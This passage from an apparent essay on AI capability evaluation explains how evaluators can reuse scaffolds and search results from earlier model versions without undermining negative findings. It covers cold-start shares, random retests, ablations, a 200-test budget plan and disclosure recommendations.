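A general scaffold that suited earlier versions can stop suiting the latest one without any visible failure. An evaluator who reuses old results therefore needs some tests that do not depend on them. Several procedures provide such tests, but each reduces the savings from the warm start.

### Reserve a share of the tests for a cold start

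The simplest safeguard is to run a warm start and an independent cold start side by side, giving most of the tests to the warm start and a fixed share e to the cold start. Anything the cold start finds in its first n tests then takes at most n/e tests in total, however misleading the old results are. If the warm start alone is s times as fast as a cold start alone, the combined search is at least (1 − e)s times as fast as a cold start alone.

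With e = 0.25, a twofold speedup drops to 1.5-fold (0.75 × 2). If the old results are useless, the evaluator needs up to 4 times (1/0.25) as many tests as with a pure cold start.

| Cold start's share e | Speedup of 1.2 becomes | Speedup of 1.6 becomes | Speedup of 2 becomes | Worst case, times slower than a cold start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.08 | 1.44 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.5 | 4 |
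| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 2 |

A value below 1 means the split search is slower than a pure cold start. Stoll and colleagues got a speedup of only 1.2 for the hardest target when they tested the old winner first after an old search of 10 tests. With a record that small, a 25% share can slow the search more than the warm start speeds it up.

The arithmetic comes from research on algorithms that use unreliable forecasts. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024) studies how to schedule jobs of unknown length on one machine. Its method runs two schedulers at once, one at rate λ that trusts the forecasts and one at rate 1 − λ that ignores them. The sum of completion times is at most 1/λ times the best possible with perfect forecasts, and at most 2/(1 − λ) times with terrible ones. The 2 is the ratio for the second scheduler running alone. *Permutation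 Predictions for Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling* (2022) gives a similar bound for several different machines.

Kumar and colleagues also show the risk of relying completely on a forecast. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b. If the skier keeps renting because the forecast is for a short season, a long season can cost any multiple of b. The search that never tested configuration C had the same flaw, however large its budget. Under a more cautious rule, the skier eventually buys despite the forecast. One version of this rule costs at most 1.5 times the optimum when the forecast is right and at most 3 times when it is wrong.

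In the survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), the user fixes the trust parameter before the uncertain part of the problem is revealed. An evaluator should likewise fix e before the release, because a few early successes with the old scaffold make it tempting to cancel the cold start.

The guarantee holds only if the cold start is independent and uses no old scores, prompts or lists of promising options. The warm start can safely use the cold start's results, because doing so doesn't change how the cold start runs. If some tests use far more money or tokens than others, e should be a share of the money or tokens. The cold start still gives no more protection than a short ordinary search, which can easily miss a rare combination and cannot test a scaffold that nobody has written.

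### Retest old failures at random

A warm-started search tends to skip configurations that failed on the old model, so the evaluator has to schedule those tests separately. To do this, the evaluator lists every recorded failure, draws some at random and runs them on the new version. If a share p of the old failures now works, the chance that m retests find at least one that works is 1 − (1 − p)^m. For p = 5%, 59 retests give a 95% chance.

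That number is right only if every test is conclusive. If a working configuration succeeds in a share q of its tests, p becomes pq in the formula. Suppose a test consists of 20 hard tasks and a configuration now solves 5% of such tasks. It will fail all 20 about 36% of the time, so q is about 64% and the evaluator needs 92 retests.

| Chance q that a test reveals a working configuration | Retests for a 95% chance of finding one (p = 5%) |
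|---|---|
| 100% | 59 |
| 64% | 92 |
| 50% | 119 |
| 20% | 299 |

Testing many failures once is better than testing a few repeatedly. At q = 50%, running 118 different failures once each gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that now works, while running 59 of them twice each gives 90%. A small record requires fewer tests, because the evaluator never draws the same failure twice. If the record holds 100 failures and five of them now work, 45 conclusive tests are enough for a 95% chance.

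The failures to retest should be drawn at random because an engineer's idea of which ones look promising comes from the old model. Failures that hit a token limit or scored zero can reasonably get a higher chance of selection, as long as every other failure keeps some chance. The retest should use the new version's token limit.

Random retests of old failures are likely to miss a rare new success. If the new model can do only one of 500 tasks that earlier versions failed, 59 retests have a 12% chance of including it. Retests also can't cover failures that nobody recorded.

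### Check that the versions agree

Before relying on old scores, an evaluator can randomly draw a dozen configurations that scored above the floor in the old record and run them on the new version. If the correlation between old and new scores is below a threshold fixed in advance, the evaluator discards the old scores and starts the search from scratch.

With 12 pairs and a threshold of 0.5, the check accepts an unrelated source about 5% of the time and rejects a source with a true correlation of 0.8 about 5% of the time. These figures assume normally distributed scores without noise. If the true correlation is 0.5, the source passes about half the time. The check adds little work when the source passes, since the search can use the 12 new scores.

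Low agreement is a good reason to drop the source, but high agreement does not show that every configuration that failed before still fails. In the earlier example with one exception among 50 configurations, a random sample of 12 would miss it 76% of the time.

Sloman, Martinelli and Kaski (2024), in *Proxy-informed Bayesian transfer learning with unknown sources*, weight each old result by its relevance. They separate causes that carry over to the new problem from causes specific to the old data, and show that wrong assumptions about the second kind can lead to negative transfer. The old tests' token limit is a cause of the second kind, so an evaluator could give less weight to runs that hit the limit and keep the rest. This protection depends on choosing good weights, and they tested it on prediction problems rather than searches.

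Methods that accept a prior during the search require a similar choice of threshold. Fehring and colleagues note that a strict threshold rejects helpful priors, while a lenient one accepts misleading ones. They suggest treating a rejection as a warning that the user can override. *DisCoMBO* also includes a fallback, and its search recovered even when it accepted every misleading prior.

The most explicit test for choosing between a warm start and a reset comes from continual reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a series of tasks by trial and reward. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent three possible starting points for each new task: a network that combines what it learned on all earlier tasks (M), the network from the latest task (f), and a random network (r), which amounts to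 a reset. A short trial measures the average reward V of each. The hypotheses are

H₀: V_M ≤ max(V_f, V_r)

H₁: V_M > max(V_f, V_r)

If the trial rejects the null hypothesis, H₀, the agent starts from the combined network. Otherwise, a second test compares the other two. Sun and colleagues say that picking the option with the highest average often works well, but recommend a rigorous test where safety is critical.

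On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, the trial took 600 of the 500,000 training steps for each task. The agent chose the combined network 95.1% of the time when a game had already appeared in the series, and chose the random network more often when the game was new. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, always continuing from the latest network was clearly worse than resetting, with a forward transfer (the gain in learning over a reset) of −0.27. The two versions of the full method scored 0.02 and −0.003. Choosing the starting point seems to have prevented the harm on those tasks, but it brought almost no saving.

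An evaluator would have to compare the best confirmed scores of a warm-started search and a cold-started one after both have run for a while. The short trial measures only how well each starting point performs at first, when an old winner will usually beat an arbitrary configuration even if a cold start would end up higher. One pair of searches gives only one comparison, so the evaluator would also need results from several past releases to judge how large a lead is meaningful. The method assumes that the available actions stay the same, which is false when a release brings new tools. Its other main assumption, that the agent knows when a new task begins, is easily met because releases have dates.

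### Remove inherited parts and try a minimal scaffold

Agreement between versions is weak evidence of which parts of an old scaffold still help. An engineer at Anthropic learned this with a scaffold for building applications. In the version for Claude Opus 4.5, a planner wrote a specification, a generator built one feature at a time in "sprints", and an evaluator tested the result of each sprint. When the engineer first cut the scaffold back drastically, performance fell, and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered.

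Removing one part at a time worked better. With Claude Opus 4.6, the generator could work coherently for more than two hours without sprints. The planner was kept because without it the model built applications with fewer features. The evaluator now checked the work at the end, and was worth its cost only on tasks near the limit of what the model could do alone. These conclusions come from one engineer's inspection of the results, not from benchmark scores. One run with the simplified scaffold took about four hours and $124, so repeating every removal many times would be expensive.

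Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a workaround that became useless within one model generation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early as it neared the limit on how much text it could handle, so engineers had the scaffold clear the history and start again from a handover note. Opus 4.5 didn't have this problem, so the resets were "dead weight".

For a scaffold with d inherited parts, the full procedure needs d + 2 configurations: the complete scaffold, d versions that each omit one part, and a minimal scaffold. Each needs many runs because, at a success rate near 50%, the difference between two sets of 100 independent runs has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 770 runs per configuration, or fewer if the evaluator compares results task by task. *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI*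 (2026) reports intervals from task-by-task comparisons for removing memory and context management together. The interval included zero for all three models, so the tests could not establish whether those parts helped or hurt.

Parts can also depend on one another. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), adding only a ledger changed a 9-billion-parameter model's score by no more than noise, compared with no scaffold. Adding both the ledger and a file of lessons raised the score by 0.076 on development tasks and 0.092 on held-out tasks. Someone who tested the ledger alone might have discarded it. If two parts do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, even though removing both hurts performance. Testing every pair would reveal both problems, but a scaffold with eight parts has 28 pairs.

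Results also depend on the choice of tasks. For a 4-billion-parameter model in the same study, removing a check that ran before the agent could finish did not lower the score on the development tasks. On the held-out tasks, it lowered the score by 0.077, and the share of runs that delivered a result fell from 88% to 73%.

*Beyond the Model* (2026) added parts one at a time to a lightweight scaffold for software tasks. A tool registry and task-specific subagents raised the scores of both models tested by 3.5 to 5.9 points, while context compression and general-purpose subagents lowered them. But on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol did much better with context compaction and retained reasoning together, so an evaluator can't decide whether to keep a part from its name alone.

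Comparing a scaffold with a minimal one is fair only if both get the same budget. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) compares a plain web agent with three methods that store workflows, skills or lessons from earlier tasks. These methods use extra tokens, so the plain agent got 15 steps per task instead of 10. It also received web pages with duplicated text removed. The table shows average success over 655 tasks on four websites, with three runs per model.

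| Model | Plain agent (%) | Best of the three methods (%) | Tokens per task, plain agent | Tokens per task, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8 | 41.0 | 74,000 | 107,000 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.7 | 29.0 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 42.1 | 40.2 | 96,000 | 126,000 |

The plain agent won with all three models, although on a second benchmark it only tied with one of the methods. Hajimiri and colleagues acknowledge that matching budgets by steps is approximate. Token counts are not always better. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found the counts reported by the developer's interface unreliable, so it compared systems with the same requested thinking budget instead.

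The minimal scaffold may itself need some adaptation. *AutoLab* (2026) found that models using mini-swe-agent, a simple scaffold designed for editing code, tended to submit too early on long optimisation tasks. It rewrote the scaffold's prompt to encourage persistence before comparing it with other scaffolds. Without that change, the comparison could have favoured well-repaired scaffolds, as METR's checks did.

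Removing parts from an old scaffold cannot show whether a new model would benefit from a part the scaffold never had. Anthropic therefore recommends removing parts that no longer help and adding new ones when a new model is released.

### Keep old guidance as advice

An evaluator can keep an old scaffold but weaken its control over the model. *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model in a minimal scaffold with a single command-line tool. Before each proposed step is executed, a second instance of the same model reads it, consults guidance adapted from the old scaffold, and either approves the step or replaces it. For example, the old scaffold for spreadsheets prevented the agent from finishing if it had overwritten filled cells. Now the reviewer gets a reminder to have the agent check those cells.

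The experiment used three benchmarks and two strong models, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Average success was 68.6% with the minimal scaffold, 78.1% with the old scaffold as code, and 81.1% with the old scaffold as advice. A reviewer with no guidance reached 69.2%, so the guidance accounts for most of the gain. Advice beat code in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, but a single combination accounted for half of its average lead. Each score is from one run.

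Ye and colleagues argue that advice should adapt better to model updates, since the reviewer decides when an old rule applies. They did not test this on successive versions of a model. The nearest evidence is that they developed the scaffold on Qwen3.5-9B and reused it on the two stronger models, which come from other developers. They did not develop a scaffold for either strong model, so they could not measure how far the reused one fell short of the best scaffold for that model.

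The reviewer has to be capable. With the weaker Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the score on one benchmark was 36% with advice and 48% with code, and the reviewer replaced two-thirds of the steps it saw. Reviewing every step also took about 2.4 times as long as running the minimal scaffold, so an evaluator needs a comparison at equal budget here too. Some parts of a scaffold, such as how it manages history, can't easily be turned into advice about the next step, and these include the parts that mattered most on ARC-AGI-3.

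### A plan for 200 tests

Suppose a new version has just come out and the evaluator can afford 200 tests, each of which runs one configuration once on 20 development tasks. The old record covers 120 configurations of the previous version, of which 80 solved nothing. The arithmetic above suggests a division like this:

| Stage | Tests | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity check | 12 | Draw from the 40 configurations that solved something, and compare old and new scores |
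| Cold start | 50 | Search the whole new space without old results |
| Warm start | 88 | Begin with the old winner, then use the old scores |
| Random retests | 28 | Draw from the 80 old failures |
| Removal tests | 12 | Remove each of five inherited parts, and try a minimal scaffold, twice each |
| Confirmation | 10 | Run the two best configurations five times each on fresh tasks |

The evaluator runs the similarity check first. If the correlation is below 0.5, the evaluator gives the 88 warm-start tests to the cold start, which then has 138. Otherwise both searches run in parallel. The warm start uses a prior that fades and reserves a share of its tests for new tools and budgets. Halfway through, when the cold start has had 25 tests and the warm start 50 (including the similarity check), the evaluator compares their best scores. If the cold start is clearly ahead, it gets the warm start's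 remaining tests.

The random retests should run early enough for the search to use their results. If a configuration that used to fail now succeeds, the evaluator deletes its old score and those of similar configurations, and lets the warm-started search explore around it. The removal tests come late because they need a good configuration to start from. With 40 runs for each variant, they can detect only large effects. The confirmation runs test each finalist with 100 fresh attempts, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points.

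If four of the 80 old failures now work, 28 conclusive retests have an 83% chance of finding at least one. If eight work, the chance is 97%. A single exception like configuration C has a 35% chance of being retested, and the cold start might also find it.

This protection leaves 100 tests for the two warm stages combined, whereas an all-cold plan with the same confirmation runs would have 190 for its search. The warm start therefore has to be 1.9 times as fast as a cold start to get as far on its own. Stoll and colleagues saw speedups that large only for the easier targets, though their old records were smaller than this one. An evaluator with a small record would do better to test the old winner once and use most of the remaining tests for a cold start.

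The plan also needs 4,000 agent runs, about four times as many as METR makes in an evaluation. AISI paid an average of $10 per run with a limit of 50 million tokens, and at that price the plan's runs would cost about $40,000. An evaluator with less money can use fewer tasks per test, but then more of the retests will be inconclusive.

### What to disclose with a negative finding

If an evaluator finds that a model can do something dangerous, and the score is sound, it doesn't matter where the successful configuration came from. A finding that the model cannot do it is only as good as the search. Readers need to know how much of that search depended on an earlier model, so the report should state:

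- which version the starting scaffold, prompt and budget came from, and what the evaluator changed
- how many tests used old results, how many belonged to an independent cold start, and which search found the best configuration
- how well old and new scores agreed, on how many shared configurations, and whether anyone overruled a failed check
- how many old failures the evaluator retested, out of how many, and how many succeeded
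- which new tools, forms of memory and budgets received few tests or none
- what share of runs ended at an inherited limit on tokens, time or attempts, and whether scores were still rising there
- how the inherited scaffold compared with a minimal one at the same budget.

AISI notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. Evaluators who report a negative finding should therefore also say which kind of user their search represents. A skilled attacker may start from a scaffold the evaluator has never seen, and need not work within the evaluator's old limits.

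With the plan above, a report might state that no configuration solved more than 10% of the tasks, that 50 of the 200 tests came from a search that didn't use old results, and that 28 of the 80 old failures were retested and failed again. If those retests were conclusive, we can say with 95% confidence that at most six of the 80 configurations now work. A decision about release should rest on this claim, which is much weaker than "the model cannot do this".
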